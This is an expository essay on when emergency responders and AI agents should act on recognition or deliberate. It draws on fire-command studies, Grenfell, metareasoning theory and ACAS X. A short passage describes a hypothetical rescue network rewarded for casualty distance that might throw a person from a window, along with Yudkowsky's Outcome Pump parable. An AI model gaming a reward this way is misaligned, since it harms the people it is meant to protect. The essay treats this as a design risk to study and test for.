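The NFCC, the council of Britain's fire chiefs, has nevertheless included the idea in its national guidance, as a "decision control process" for commanders. The process requires only modest deliberation, since the commander examines one action and doesn't have to think of a second. An AI agent could ask the same questions about whatever action it has recognised, which would take much less time than working through several. The answers would be useful only if they could change what the agent did, and an agent might act first and compose its reasons afterwards.

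### The sinkhole and the flat fire

British fire services expect commanders to ask the three questions for every important decision, and to notice when an incident calls for more thought than usual. Standard operating procedures cover routine emergencies. Under "operational discretion", commanders may depart from these procedures to save a life, to stop an incident from escalating, or when doing nothing might lead other people to put themselves in danger.

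Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, tested whether commanders depart from standard procedure when they are supposed to. They put 43 commanders, who had served nearly 23 years on average, through two simulated incidents on the same day. In one, five young children had fallen down a deep sinkhole in a remote place. Procedure was to call rope rescue specialists and wait, but the scenario met all the conditions for departing from it. A commander might lower a firefighter on equipment that could not bring anyone back up.

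The other incident was a contained fire in a high-rise flat, with little risk to life or property. The procedure was to send in two crews with hoses, one to fight the fire and one to protect the first crew's way out. Commanders had no good reason to depart from it, but some sent in only one crew, to fight the fire.

| | Departed from procedure at the flat fire | Kept to procedure at the flat fire | Total |
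|---|---|---|---|
| Departed from procedure at the sinkhole | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Kept to procedure at the sinkhole | 18 | 15 | 33 |
| Total | 23 | 20 | 43 |

Only five commanders did what the guidance intended, departing from procedure at the sinkhole and keeping to it at the flat fire. Eighteen did the reverse, keeping to procedure at the sinkhole and departing from it at the flat fire. Commanders who departed from procedure at the sinkhole were no more likely than the others to do so at the flat fire. Half of them did, compared with just over half of those who had kept to it at the sinkhole.

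Butler and colleagues suspect that stress is the cause. Laboratory studies found that people under stress fall back on rules and habits, and the incidents that justify leaving the rules are often the most stressful. To check, they took a drop of blood from the commanders before and after each incident and measured how strongly the white cells reacted to a chemical, because recent stress weakens the reaction. The reaction was weaker after the sinkhole but not after the flat fire. The commanders' own ratings of pressure differed less between the two incidents and were clearly higher for the sinkhole at only one of four points.

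This shows that the sinkhole was more stressful, but not that stress made commanders follow the procedure. Testing that would require comparing more and less stressed commanders at the same incident, or running one incident at two levels of stress. The two incidents also differed in what departing from the procedure would involve. Sending one crew into a flat without waiting for the second is a short cut that a commander might take out of habit. Lowering a firefighter into a hole with no way of getting out could leave six people to rescue instead of five, so a commander could think hard about it and still decide to wait for the specialists.

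For the same reason, departing from procedure is a poor measure of deliberation. The researchers treat following procedure as the automatic choice and using discretion as the deliberate one, but they coded what commanders did, not how they decided. The 18 commanders may have deliberated at the wrong fire, or they may hardly have deliberated at all. Either way, they didn't depart from procedure under the conditions the fire service had set for doing so, which is a problem for a system that relies on commanders to spot the exceptions.

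Seniority didn't help much. Of the 11 most senior commanders, five departed from procedure at the sinkhole, compared with five of the other 32. But eight of the 11 also departed from procedure at the flat fire, and only one handled both incidents correctly according to the guidance. The sample is small, but senior commanders seemed more willing to depart from procedure and no better at judging when to do so.

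This is plausibly because commanders get little chance to learn when to abandon a procedure. Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition deserves trust where a situation has regular patterns and the person has had enough chance to learn them. Commanders see many ordinary fires, so they can learn what those look like. But they see very few incidents that justify abandoning a procedure, and when they do abandon one, they seldom find out what would have happened otherwise. A commander can therefore be an expert on fires and still not recognize when that expertise no longer applies. The same is probably true of an AI agent trained mostly on routine emergencies, and its builders shouldn't assume that an agent that handles those well has learned when to stop and think.

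More thought doesn't always help either. *Redundant Deliberation about Negative Consequences* is about the opposite failing, decision inertia, in which emergency responders keep going over what might go wrong and don't commit to anything. At the sinkhole, an observer might find it hard to tell a commander in this state from one who had sensibly decided to wait.

### More people looking

A second commander might notice that an incident is unusual when the first does not. Wolbers tested this with 112 Dutch commanders, who watched five videos of the industrial fire described earlier. The fire begins in a garage and spreads to a laundry, where a hidden ecstasy laboratory explodes, part of the building collapses and a firefighter goes missing. Forty-four commanders watched alone, 34 worked in pairs that could talk only between videos, and 34 worked in pairs that could talk throughout.

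After each video they judged 15 statements true or false. The commanders who worked alone had the highest median score overall, at 73 out of 100, compared with 70 for those who talked between videos and 67 for those who talked throughout. On comprehension, however, those who talked between videos scored 77, compared with 75 for those who worked alone and 70 for those who talked throughout. Talking with a partner therefore harmed commanders' understanding of the fire only when they did it during the videos, presumably because it is hard to hold a conversation and watch a fire properly at the same time.

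These findings are preliminary, and the statistics contain an error. With three groups, the test result reported for the overall score implies a p-value of about 0.00003, but the paper gives 0.004. The difference would be significant with either figure. More seriously, the score counts every statement equally, so, as Wolbers points out, it doesn't show whether a commander missed a crucial signal. A commander could score well while overlooking the blue barrels that reveal the laboratory.

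Wolbers recommends that a second commander look at the scene before speaking to the first, and then concentrate on abnormal signs the first may have missed. A drone or a vision model could also do this, but it would be more likely to repeat the first commander's mistakes if it started from that commander's description of the fire.

Bigger groups don't necessarily deliberate more. In *Understanding how groups make strategic decisions in emergencies*, Wilkinson (2020) studied the committees of emergency services and public bodies that set strategy for major incidents in the UK, using footage from national exercises. These included a four-day exercise in London with 4,000 responders and 2,500 volunteers playing casualties. Some groups mostly sought information and others mostly acted, but all of them rarely considered alternatives, even though the official model for these committees includes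 a step for identifying options.

This makes it less likely that the officers at the pumping station compared options simply because they were deciding in meetings.

### Grenfell Tower

In June 2017 a kitchen fire in a fourth-floor flat at Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block in west London, spread to the building's combustible cladding and reached the top in a little over half an hour. The fire killed 72 people. For much of the night the London Fire Brigade told residents to stay in their flats.

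"Stay put" is usually good advice. Designers of tower blocks intend each flat to contain a fire long enough for a crew to put it out, so people in other flats are safer staying inside than using a smoky staircase. The flat fire in Butler's experiment was of this kind. At Grenfell the fire spread from flat to flat up the outside of the building, so the advice no longer had any basis.

The public inquiry's first report, published in 2019, found that commanders could and should have decided between 1.30 and 1.50 am to evacuate the tower, and that this would probably have saved lives. The brigade didn't abandon the advice until after 2.30. The inquiry also found that the commanders had no training in recognising when a building needed evacuating or in organising an evacuation.

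Dany Cotton, then head of the brigade, had told the inquiry that she would not change anything the brigade did that night. After the report came out, she said she was disappointed by its criticism of individual staff, who had faced unprecedented circumstances. Her view is closer to the report's than it sounds, because if the brigade had never taught its commanders to recognise a failing building, much of the fault lay in their preparation rather than in how hard they thought that night.

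Grenfell also shows that a mismatch between what a commander expects and what he sees may not be enough by itself to change his plan. Flames running up the outside of a tower are a very large mismatch for a commander who expects the fire to stay in one flat, but giving up a familiar procedure is much harder without another one to turn to. The captain in Klein's story could order his men out of the house. At Grenfell, the alternative was to bring a great many people down a single staircase, which nobody had practised.

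One remedy is to decide in advance what would make the procedure wrong. The brigade could have set a trigger for reconsidering "stay put", such as fire reaching a second floor via the outside wall. Hazebroek and colleagues propose similar aids for Dutch commanders, including a "stop sign" to interrupt automatic behaviour and an "egg timer" to keep track of time. With a trigger, a commander under stress doesn't have to notice when to reflect. But someone has to foresee the failure to write the trigger, so it would be of little use in a wholly new kind of emergency.

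Letting people depart from instructions can also be dangerous. The disaster led to criticism of commanders for keeping to a procedure too long, but the inquiry's second report also asked the fire chiefs to consider whether, and when, to discourage firefighters from departing from their instructions on their own initiative. According to NFCC's *Ineffective decision-making by non-command personnel* (2026), the council has responded by drawing up an addition to its incident command guidance that covers firefighters who are not in charge.

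### Simulated fires and known endings

Most of these experiments used simulated fires that couldn't hurt anyone. Butler and colleagues accept that their simulated sinkhole probably caused less stress than a real one would. If stress does push people towards procedure, commanders at a real incident may be even less willing to depart from it than the experiment suggests. But the prospect of a child's death might make some of them more willing.

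Simulations also do little to reward a commander who is good at finding things out, by asking the right person or going up to feel the roof. In Cohen-Hatton and Honey's incidents, the actors had scripts and answered "I don't know" to any question the scripts didn't cover.

Cohen-Hatton and Honey reply that commanders with standard training went from assessment to action in all three of their settings, just as they did at real incidents. That is good evidence that simulations reproduce this habit. But once commanders in the simulations had a plan, they usually carried it out, whereas at real incidents they were as likely to go back and reassess the situation as to act on the plan. Perhaps a real fire changes more while the commander is planning. If so, simulations will make planning look more useful than it is.

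Real incidents have the opposite problem, because the people who study them already know how they ended. At 1.30 a.m. the commanders at Grenfell had to weigh a fire that was plainly out of control against an evacuation that might kill people on the stairs. The inquiry judged them knowing that 72 people had died. Had they evacuated and lost 20 people on the staircase, an inquiry might well have asked why they gave up advice that had worked at so many other fires, and nobody could have shown how many deaths they had prevented. The inquiry could still be right, since the flames on the outside of the tower were visible at the time. But the 20-minute window is a judgment about what a well-prepared commander would have done, and these commanders had not been well prepared.

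Butler's experiment avoids this because, before anyone took part, two recently retired commanders decided which incident justified a departure. But the standard is only as good as their opinion. For a real fire, an investigator could show the evidence available at each moment to commanders who don't know the outcome, and ask what they would order next. Wolbers's videos would suit this well, but an investigator using Grenfell would have to disguise it, because British commanders know how it ended.

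## When thinking is worth the delay in theory

Thinking longer usually improves a decision, but in an emergency the delay makes even a good decision less useful. In the 1980s, computer scientists began working out how a machine could weigh the improvement against the harm from delay. Their theory shows which quantities affect this tradeoff and by how much.

### The value of computation

The theory treats thinking as one of the actions an agent can choose. Under Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald's standard definition, which *Learning to select computations* (2017) sets out, the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's decision minus what the agent loses by computing. The agent should keep thinking as long as some computation has a positive value, then take the best action it has found.

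The improvement from a computation includes whatever it makes possible later, because the benefit of thinking often comes all at once. A robot comparing two ways out of a flat may learn nothing useful until it has evaluated both. If it counted only the benefit of the next second of thought, it would never start the comparison.

In an emergency the main cost is delay. Eric Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) deals with delay by multiplication. Let q(t) be the quality of the decision after *t* seconds of thought, and let D(t) be a discount that starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the situation gets worse. Acting after *t* seconds is then worth

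q(t) × D(t)

As the agent thinks, its decision improves but the situation loses value. The product of decision quality and remaining value usually has a peak, and the agent should act there. At the peak, the decision is improving by the same percentage each second as the situation is deteriorating. Suppose the situation loses a third of one per cent of its value every second, and the agent currently has a 70 per cent chance of being right. Another ten seconds of thought is worthwhile only if it raises that chance above 72.4 per cent.

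Horvitz illustrates this with an automated system watching an intensive-care patient who is struggling to breathe. The system has to estimate the probability of a certain condition and decide whether to start a costly treatment. It could run many random simulations, which are slow but become precise, or use a simplified model that gives a rough answer sooner. While the patient is declining slowly, the simulations are the better choice. If the patient becomes critically short of oxygen, the simplified model is better. If blood pressure suddenly collapses, a stored default rule may be better than both because it is available immediately, even though more time would never improve it.

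The patient is hypothetical and Horvitz drew the curves by hand, so this is an argument rather than a measurement. But it means an agent can't choose how to decide from the type of emergency alone. It also needs to know how fast things are getting worse, which is part of situation assessment and may be hard to judge through smoke.

Deciding whether to think also takes time, which Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, count as part of the total delay. This time can be considerable. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, studied an agent that can make only a few computations or observations to find out what state the world is in, and must choose which ones. They proved that this problem is NP-hard even in a restricted form, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A robot deciding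 whether to feel a wall, open a door or call out for survivors faces a problem of this sort. The proof concerns the worst case, and a rough rule might work well at most fires, but finding the best set of checks could easily take longer than carrying them out.

Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), propose that designers look for the program that does best overall on a given machine in a given environment, even if it sometimes thinks for too long or too little. They mention a chess program that would always find the right move but take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Making such a program decide before every move whether more thinking is worthwhile would only add to the work. For a rescue robot, designers could instead choose a fixed rule such as "take at most 20 seconds to compare routes if you can see flames". The rule would be wrong at some fires, but applying it would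 take almost no computation.

Engineers probably have to set such limits, because current models don't reliably set their own. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) cites a finding by Fan and colleagues that when reasoning models divide a fixed amount of thinking between tasks, the points each task is worth only weakly affect how much thinking it gets. A robot with the same weakness might spend about as much thought on a smoking toaster as on an unconscious person.

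### Answers that are ready at any moment

Delay does less damage if the agent always has something to act on. An interruptible algorithm, also called an anytime algorithm, quickly produces a rough answer and then improves it, so the agent can stop the algorithm whenever it needs to act. Russell and Subramanian credit the idea to Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy, and to Horvitz, who called such algorithms flexible. A robot using one might have a rough plan, such as "leave by the front door", after two seconds and a comparison of both routes after forty seconds.

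Even an algorithm that needs its time limit in advance can work this way. The agent runs it with a limit of one second, then two, then four, doubling each time and keeping the latest finished answer. If the agent is interrupted at any point after the first second, that answer comes from a run at least a quarter as long as the elapsed time.

Dean, Kaelbling and colleagues (1993), in *Deliberation Scheduling for Time-Critical Sequential Decision Making*, studied how to divide limited thinking time between different kinds of thinking. Their simulated robot had to find its way around the fourth floor of Brown University's computer science department. The map had 166 locations, and the robot could face four ways in each, giving 664 possible states. One move in five failed, and some locations were traps, such as a stairwell the robot might fall into.

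The robot planned for only a small set of the 664 states, those it was likely to pass through, and relied on simple reflexes everywhere else. Dean and colleagues call this set the envelope. The robot could spend time enlarging the envelope or improving its plan within it. The researchers measured beforehand how much extra planning helped in different circumstances, collecting 380,000 data points. The robot used these data to look up how many states to add in each round to get the most improvement for the time spent.

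In a second experiment, with 5,688 states, the robot moved and planned at the same time. It averaged 71 steps over 25 journeys. A robot that planned for the whole building and received an updated plan after each round of calculation took 87, and one that received no plan until the calculation had finished took 246. The difference between 71 and 87 is small, and the software still had bugs, but both results are far enough below 246 to strongly support acting on unfinished plans.

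The experiment leaves out most of what makes a fire difficult. Dean and colleagues assumed that the robot always knew which state it was in, so situation assessment took no time and never failed. They also couldn't calculate how bad it would be for the robot to leave its envelope, since that depended on plans it hadn't made yet. Instead, they picked a probability that it would return and adjusted it until the results looked reasonable. That probability determined how much effort the robot put into avoiding unplanned situations. Those situations matter most in an emergency, and a designer would have little basis for choosing the probability.

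Language models that reason before answering are partly interruptible. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) cut several models off partway through maths and programming problems. Later interruptions generally produced better answers, as with a true anytime algorithm. But models stopped early often continued reasoning inside the answer, which made the answer up to ten times longer. A robot's controller that allowed two seconds for an answer might therefore have to wait much longer.

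Asking the models to hurry also caused errors. On harder tasks, some abandoned their reasoning at once and gave a wrong answer, which the researchers call panic. This accounted for over 90 per cent of the new errors. Accuracy also fell by up to 60 per cent when new information arrived late in the reasoning. That is worrying for emergencies, where a robot halfway through comparing routes may find that a wall it took to be cool is hot. A short extra instruction fixed the problem on easier maths but only reduced it on harder tasks. The main results come from open models that are now well behind the best, and the tests had no lives at stake, so the size of these effects may not carry over, but a builder would still need to test for each of them.

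An expert can get a first answer from recognition and use the remaining time to improve it. *Untangling the Mystery of Intuitive-Analytic Interactions in Crisis Response Operations* (Okoli and Ogwu, 2024) describes one model of this process, the recognition/metacognition model, which Cohen and colleagues developed after studying military personnel. They thought Klein's model offered too little when a situation matched nothing the expert knew. In their model, the expert recognises a situation, then checks this assessment for gaps, doubtful assumptions and conflicting evidence. The expert may then look for more information, revise an assumption or think of another option.

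Okoli and Ogwu apply this to the airliner that lost both engines to a flock of geese over New York in January 2009. Captain Chesley Sullenberger had 208 seconds before the aircraft reached the Hudson River. He first meant to return to LaGuardia, but judged that the aircraft was too low and too slow. He briefly considered Teterboro, in New Jersey, and rejected it as too far away. He chose the river, and everyone survived. He hadn't faced this emergency before, but he could test each option against one familiar quantity, the energy the aircraft had left. An unfamiliar emergency may therefore take little time to think through if the options are few and a single fact rules most of them out. However, this is only one case, and a successful one, and Okoli and Ogwu are guessing when they suggest that he was also examining other options subconsciously.

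### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how speed, accuracy and familiarity combine. The right action is worth 1 if the agent takes it immediately, and exp(−t/300) if the agent takes *t* seconds to decide. The wrong action is worth 0. This curve describes an escape route that has roughly a 1 in 300 chance of closing each second. Half the value is gone after 208 seconds, which happens to match Sullenberger's time limit.

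Recognition takes 5 seconds. It is right 90 per cent of the time in familiar cases and 50 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Deliberation takes 60 seconds and is right 95 per cent and 85 per cent of the time. Multiplying accuracy by the value that remains gives these scores:

| | Recognition | Deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar case | 0.90 × 0.983 = 0.885 | 0.95 × 0.819 = 0.778 |
| Unfamiliar case | 0.50 × 0.983 = 0.492 | 0.85 × 0.819 = 0.696 |

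Deliberation takes 55 seconds longer. The delay is easily worth it in unfamiliar cases, where deliberation improves accuracy by 35 percentage points, but not in familiar ones, where the gain is five points.

An agent that can't tell which kind of case it faces has to use one method for all of them. Let *f* be the share of cases that are familiar. The two methods score the same when

0.885f + 0.492(1 − f) = 0.778f + 0.696(1 − f)

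which gives *f* = 0.66. If more than about 66 per cent of cases are familiar, the agent should rely on recognition, and otherwise it should deliberate.

That figure moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Change to the example | Share of familiar cases above which recognition is better |
|---|---|
| None | 66% |
| Deliberation takes 30 s | 92% |
| Deliberation takes 120 s | 24% |
| Value decays half as fast (t/600) | 89% |
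| Value decays twice as fast (t/150) | 27% |
| A wrong action scores −1 instead of 0 | 91% |

Deliberation does better than recognition even when every case is familiar, as long as it takes less than about 21 seconds. When the fire is three times as fast, recognition does better even if every case is unfamiliar, though only by 0.476 to 0.466. The advantage of deliberation will therefore grow as computers get faster, provided that the delay comes from computing. A robot that has to walk down the hall to see what is burning gains much less from a faster chip.

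The last row matters because taking the wrong action in a fire can be much worse than doing nothing. If opening the wrong door does as much harm as a prompt rescue does good, the agent should deliberate unless more than nine in ten cases are familiar to it.

The shape of the decay also matters. Suppose the robot knows that the hall will stay passable for exactly two minutes and that it needs 30 seconds to get through. It can then think for a minute and still have time to leave, so deliberation scores 0.95 to recognition's 0.90 even in familiar cases. If the hall will close after 80 seconds, a minute of thought leaves too little time to get through. Now suppose the closing time is as uncertain as before, but the robot can watch the hall while it thinks and, just before the hall closes, act on its first answer and dash through. In familiar cases, deliberation would then score 0.926 to recognition's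 0.885. An interruptible agent could gain this advantage, though fires don't often give such a clear last warning.

An agent that could tell familiar cases from unfamiliar ones would do better than either method alone. With 66 per cent of cases familiar, it would score 0.82 instead of 0.75, so a perfect check would be worth up to 26 seconds of delay. If an imperfect check takes no time and is equally reliable in both kinds of case, it has to be right 83 per cent of the time to do better than relying on recognition when 90 per cent of cases are familiar. When 99 per cent are familiar, it has to be right 98 per cent of the time, because otherwise its false warnings waste more time than its true ones save. Rarer unfamiliar cases also leave fewer examples for training or testing the check.

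Checking may also be impossible in some cases. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* describes a limit, derived by Jhawar and Wang, on how well any method can choose how to adapt when two settings produce the same evidence but call for different actions. A basement fire that looks exactly like a back-room fire from the hall would be such a case, and the agent would have to gather different evidence.

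### When recognition deserves trust

The example assumes that recognition is right 90 per cent of the time in familiar cases. This assumption depends on Kahneman and Klein's two conditions for trusting intuition: the cues must reliably predict what will happen or which actions will work, and the practice must be prolonged, with quick, clear feedback.

They think firefighting satisfies the first condition fairly well, since a burning building very probably gives early signs that it is about to collapse. Share prices don't satisfy it, because any public sign that a share would rise would already have raised its price. An environment can also be regular without giving anyone the chance to learn its regularities. Their example is a skyscraper fire in which the heat shielding around the structural supports is unexpectedly damaged. Steel weakens predictably as it heats, but the firefighters inside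 have never been in such a building.

An AI agent trained on records of real emergencies has the same problem with the second condition, because those records contain few floor collapses and backdrafts. If it gets 30 collapses right in a row, its true error rate could still be nearly one in ten, since an agent with that error rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of such a run. The records also often lack clear feedback, since they don't show how the alternatives would have turned out.

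Simulators solve the shortage. An agent can fight a million simulated fires and find out immediately whether each decision worked. Programmers can also restart a fire to try the other choice. That meets the second condition better than any human career could. But the agent learns the simulator's cues. If simulated smoke always comes out close to the fire, the agent will learn that smoke shows where the fire is, and it would be wrong at the plastics factory in Klein's interviews. It would meet both conditions in the simulator but possibly neither at a real fire, where the cues might differ and it has had no practice.

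Kahneman and Klein also discuss what the psychologist Robin Hogarth calls "wicked" environments, in which feedback is misleading. An early 20th-century doctor was good at predicting which patients would develop typhoid because he was infecting them: he checked his hunches by feeling their tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients. A rescue agent could be misled similarly. If it judges some casualties to be beyond help and leaves them until last, more of them will die. Its judgment will then appear correct in its records, and further training on those records would make it more confident.

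An agent's confidence may be a poor guide to when it should deliberate. Kahneman and Klein advise against trusting people's confidence in their own judgments because it often depends much more on how well the available information fits together than on how good the information is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make people very certain. A robot with four cameras could have the same problem. If all four are looking through the same smoke, their images will agree, and a careless design would count that as four independent confirmations. Builders can measure how often an agent that reports 90 per cent confidence is right, but a good result on familiar fires doesn't show that its confidence is reliable on unfamiliar ones.

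Klein emphasises experts who notice that a case is strange, such as doctors who see that a patient's symptoms fit no familiar category. Kahneman emphasises professionals who are good at one task and become overconfident at a related one. They reconcile these views by distinguishing between noticing something odd in the outside world, which people can learn to do, and judging whether their own intuitions are sound, which they do badly.

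This is a reason for an AI agent to switch to deliberation when its observations don't match its predictions, not only when its confidence is low. In the house where the floor collapsed, for instance, an agent could have measured whether the water was cooling the room, and its confidence would not have affected the reading. The check fails if an unfamiliar fire behaves as a familiar one would, or if the difference appears too late to act on. It also depends on an accurate prediction, so the agent has to know what a normal fire would do next.

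### What explicit outcome models offer and omit

Deliberation needs some way of predicting consequences. One good reason to use an explicit outcome model is that engineers can inspect it. If the robot leaves by the wrong door, they can look up the probabilities it assigned to a kitchen fire and to survival by each route. They can then find out whether it misjudged the fire, mispredicted the smoke or left out the balcony, and correct that part. A system that only matches scenes to actions gives them much less to inspect.

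The other reason is that a model can handle new combinations of familiar things. Ten features of a fire with four possible values each make over a million combinations, and no set of examples will cover them all. If a model describes separately how smoke spreads, how long a door resists heat and how fast the robot can carry an adult, the robot can combine these parts to assess a flat it has never seen.

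This works only if the parts combine as the model assumes. Horvitz notes that treating factors as independent makes the calculations much easier, but that it is simple to construct cases where this goes badly wrong. A backdraft is one example, because trapped hot gases and an open door may each be manageable alone but can be explosive together. Probability and utility theory guarantee consistent reasoning about whatever is in the model, but, as Horvitz points out, they don't tell the designer which possibilities to include or in how much detail.

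Kahneman and Klein's requirements for replacing human judgement with an algorithm include a sound list of variables, a reliably measurable result, a body of similar cases, and conditions that are unlikely to change. An unfamiliar emergency lacks at least the similar cases, almost by definition. A model built on the physics of heat and smoke needs fewer of them than a statistical model does, but it still needs values that physics doesn't supply.

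Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) is a parable about that last gap. Your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and you can't go in because you are in a wheelchair. You have an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until a result you specify comes about. It can't take instructions in English, so you show it a photograph of your mother and set it to prefer futures in which she is further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body away from the building, which satisfies your specification.

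You could forbid explosions, but then she might fall from a second-storey window and break her neck. Each correction rules out one disaster and leaves others. You wanted her alive, uninjured and preferably not terrified. You would accept losing the family dog to save her, but would rather keep it. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality.

In a note added in 2024, he stresses that the parable is about how complicated human values are, and that he didn't mean an advanced AI would be unable to understand them. The device in the story isn't an AI. A modern language model would correctly infer that the woman in the wheelchair wants her mother alive, but that doesn't help if a separate planner chooses the robot's actions by maximising a score somebody typed in.

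The conclusion is also stronger than a rescue robot needs. The Outcome Pump can bring about almost anything, including events nobody has thought of, whereas a robot that can only walk, carry and open doors has far fewer ways to satisfy a bad instruction, but it still has some. In the flat example, if a kitchen fire and a living-room fire are equally likely, the front door gives the person on the bedroom floor a 0.65 chance of survival and the balcony gives 0.55. Now suppose that opening the front door would let smoke into the only staircase and cause an average of 0.2 deaths among the neighbours. Counting those deaths lowers the front door's score to 0.45, so the balcony is better. A model that covers only the person in the flat will choose the front door even if all its calculations are correct.

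An engineer reading that model could notice that the neighbours are missing, which is an advantage over a system nobody can read. But she would have to think of them herself, because inspection shows what a model contains, and omissions are harder to see.

### Whether recognition escapes the problem

Yudkowsky observes that if someone asked you to rescue their mother from a burning building, "it wouldn't even occur to you to explode the building". People never think of such plans, so they don't have to weigh and reject them. Recognition might protect a machine in the same way. An agent that learned from rescuers would choose among the things rescuers do, such as carrying people out, raising ladders and closing doors, and blowing up the building would not be one of the options.

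A deliberating agent could get this protection by comparing only actions that rescuers commonly take. It would then have fewer ways to exploit a flaw in its values, but it would also miss unusual actions that are better. For example, an agent restricted to the standard rescue equipment would not have considered the ladder belt in the road-sign rescue.

Recognition avoids the wildest failures, but its examples also contain values, and some of them won't suit a machine. A commander who keeps his crew out of a building that may collapse is weighing the lives of firefighters against the life of someone inside. A robot that copies him will also stay out, even when going in would endanger only the robot. It will do so because the rescuer in every example it learned from was a person, not because anyone decided that the robot was worth as much as a firefighter.

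Training examples also contain mistakes. An agent trained on records in which doctors had mistaken women's heart disease for anxiety would learn to do the same, and would score well if testers graded it against those records.

The protection disappears if the agent didn't learn from people. Suppose engineers train a fast network in a simulator, rewarding it for the distance between the casualty and the fire. At the scene, the network reacts without comparing options, so it looks like recognition. But training has already searched for the actions that earn the most reward, which could include throwing the casualty out of a window if the simulator doesn't model the fall. A precomputed policy such as the aircraft collision table has the same weakness, because each entry reflects the values in the model that produced it.

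Builders can look for values of this kind by changing one fact at a time. They might show the agent the same unsafe building twice, once with a firefighter at the door and once with a replaceable robot, or add a family to the staircase and see whether the agent still opens the front door. If its choice never changes, it is probably ignoring something that should matter. The test works equally well on a planner and on a network that only reacts, but as with reading an outcome model, someone has to think of each fact to test.

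## Simulated agents that recognise, plan or do both

In *On the realization of the recognition-primed decision model for artificial agents* (2019), Danial, Smith and colleagues at Memorial University of Newfoundland turned Klein's description of fire commanders into a computer program. They judged it by whether it made the same choices as people in the same emergency. The program is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much a programmer has to supply before a machine can recognise anything.

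In the simulated emergency, a worker is in a cabin on an offshore platform when fire breaks out in the galley. An alarm sounds, and an announcement tells everyone to assemble in the mess hall. The fire then spreads, the alarm changes, and everyone has to go to the lifeboats instead. By then, smoke may have blocked the usual route or filled the mess hall. Seventeen people with repeated training had already gone through this scenario in a virtual environment, and the researchers had recordings of what each did.

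The program stores its knowledge of the two kinds of situation, fire and evacuation, as ten rules. One rule is that people who listen to an announcement, understand it and know which assembly point it means will intend to go there. People sometimes break such rules, so the researchers gave each rule a weight, using a method called a Markov logic network. If *x* is one complete description of what might be going on, its probability is

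P(x) = (1/Z) × exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(x) )

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule *i*, nᵢ(x) is the number of times the rule holds in *x*, and Z scales the probabilities so they add up to 1. If two descriptions are the same except that one breaks a rule of weight 2 once, that one is about 7.4 times less likely. The program learned the weights from 80 per cent of the recorded behaviour, including the mistakes in it. A version trained on someone who always confused the two alarms would probably confuse them too.

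The program matches a situation by calculating how probable each kind is, given the available cues. It accepts a kind if its probability is above 0.6 and every other kind is below 0.12. If no kind meets these conditions, the program uses general facts. For example, smoke is a hazard, an assembly point with a hazard in it is unusable, and people who can't use the mess hall should go to the lifeboats.

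A third part of the program simulates carrying out the plan. In one run, the researchers removed the main escape route from the program's memory. The program estimated that it was more likely to be trapped on that route than on the secondary one, so it took the secondary route. This step was closer to deliberation because the program compared the two routes, whereas Klein's commander would have imagined the first and thought of another only if the first failed.

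Danial and colleagues tested the program on three people whose recordings they had kept out of the training data, once before the alarm changed and once after. In all six comparisons, the program headed for the same assembly point as the person, though in one case for a different reason. That participant went straight to the lifeboats in every scenario, whatever the alarm. The program had information only about smoke coming from a vent in the mess hall, and inferred from it that the mess hall was unusable.

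There were only six comparisons, and the researchers had chosen the two thresholds to bring the program's results close to the people's. The program's results also don't seem to follow those thresholds. In the first comparison it gave fire a probability of 0.94 and evacuation 0.64, so by the published rule it should not have recognised a fire, but the researchers report that it did.

A bigger problem is that the cues included some information about where each person went, which the program was supposed to predict. One cue was whether the person had understood the announcement. The researchers judged this from the recordings, partly by whether the person then went where the announcement said. The program also did no perceiving of its own, because the researchers decided what each person had seen and heard.

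### Deliberation done in advance

ACAS X, the aircraft collision avoidance system, represents each situation as a state, which is a combination of values, so it doesn't need a list of named situations. According to Katz and colleagues, the versions that tell pilots to climb or descend use five variables: the difference in height between the two aircraft, how fast each is climbing or descending, the instruction the pilot already has, and the number of seconds until the aircraft are too close horizontally. In each state, the system can either give an instruction, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute", or give none.

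A near collision carries a very large penalty, and giving, strengthening or reversing an instruction carries a small one. Without the small penalties, the best policy would be to order a climb or descent at the slightest risk, and pilots would soon stop trusting the system.

The backward calculation that fills the system's table is called dynamic programming. Here is a small example with invented numbers. Two aircraft collide if they are at the same level when they meet. A collision carries a penalty of 100, and each instruction carries a penalty of 1. Without an instruction, our aircraft stays at its level with probability 0.6, drifts up one level with probability 0.2, and drifts down one level with probability 0.2. If the system issues a "climb" instruction, the aircraft rises one level with probability 0.8 and otherwise stays at its level because the pilot is slow.

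One step before the meeting, if the aircraft are level with each other, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 100 = 60. Climbing has an expected penalty of 1 + 0.2 × 100 = 21, so it is better. If our aircraft is already one level higher, doing nothing has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 100 = 20, while climbing again has a penalty of only 1 because it can't lead to a collision.

The next calculation goes back one more step, with the aircraft level again, and uses the costs just calculated in place of the collision cost. By symmetry, being one level lower also costs 1, so doing nothing costs 0.6 × 21 + 0.4 × 1 = 13. Climbing costs 1 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 21 = 6. Climbing early is much safer because a slow pilot gets a second chance, and the calculation includes that chance without listing every path the aircraft could follow.

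Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos helped to design the full-scale version and describe it in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012). It needed up to 10 million states. There are more possible paths through these states than particles in the universe, but a single thread on a desktop computer finished the calculation in about ten minutes and produced a table of about 300 megabytes.

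In flight, the system takes new measurements every second. They are imprecise, so it keeps a set of possible states with a probability for each, and scores every action by

Σₛ P(s) × Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the table's value for action *a* in state *s*. Situation assessment happens in flight and supplies P(s).

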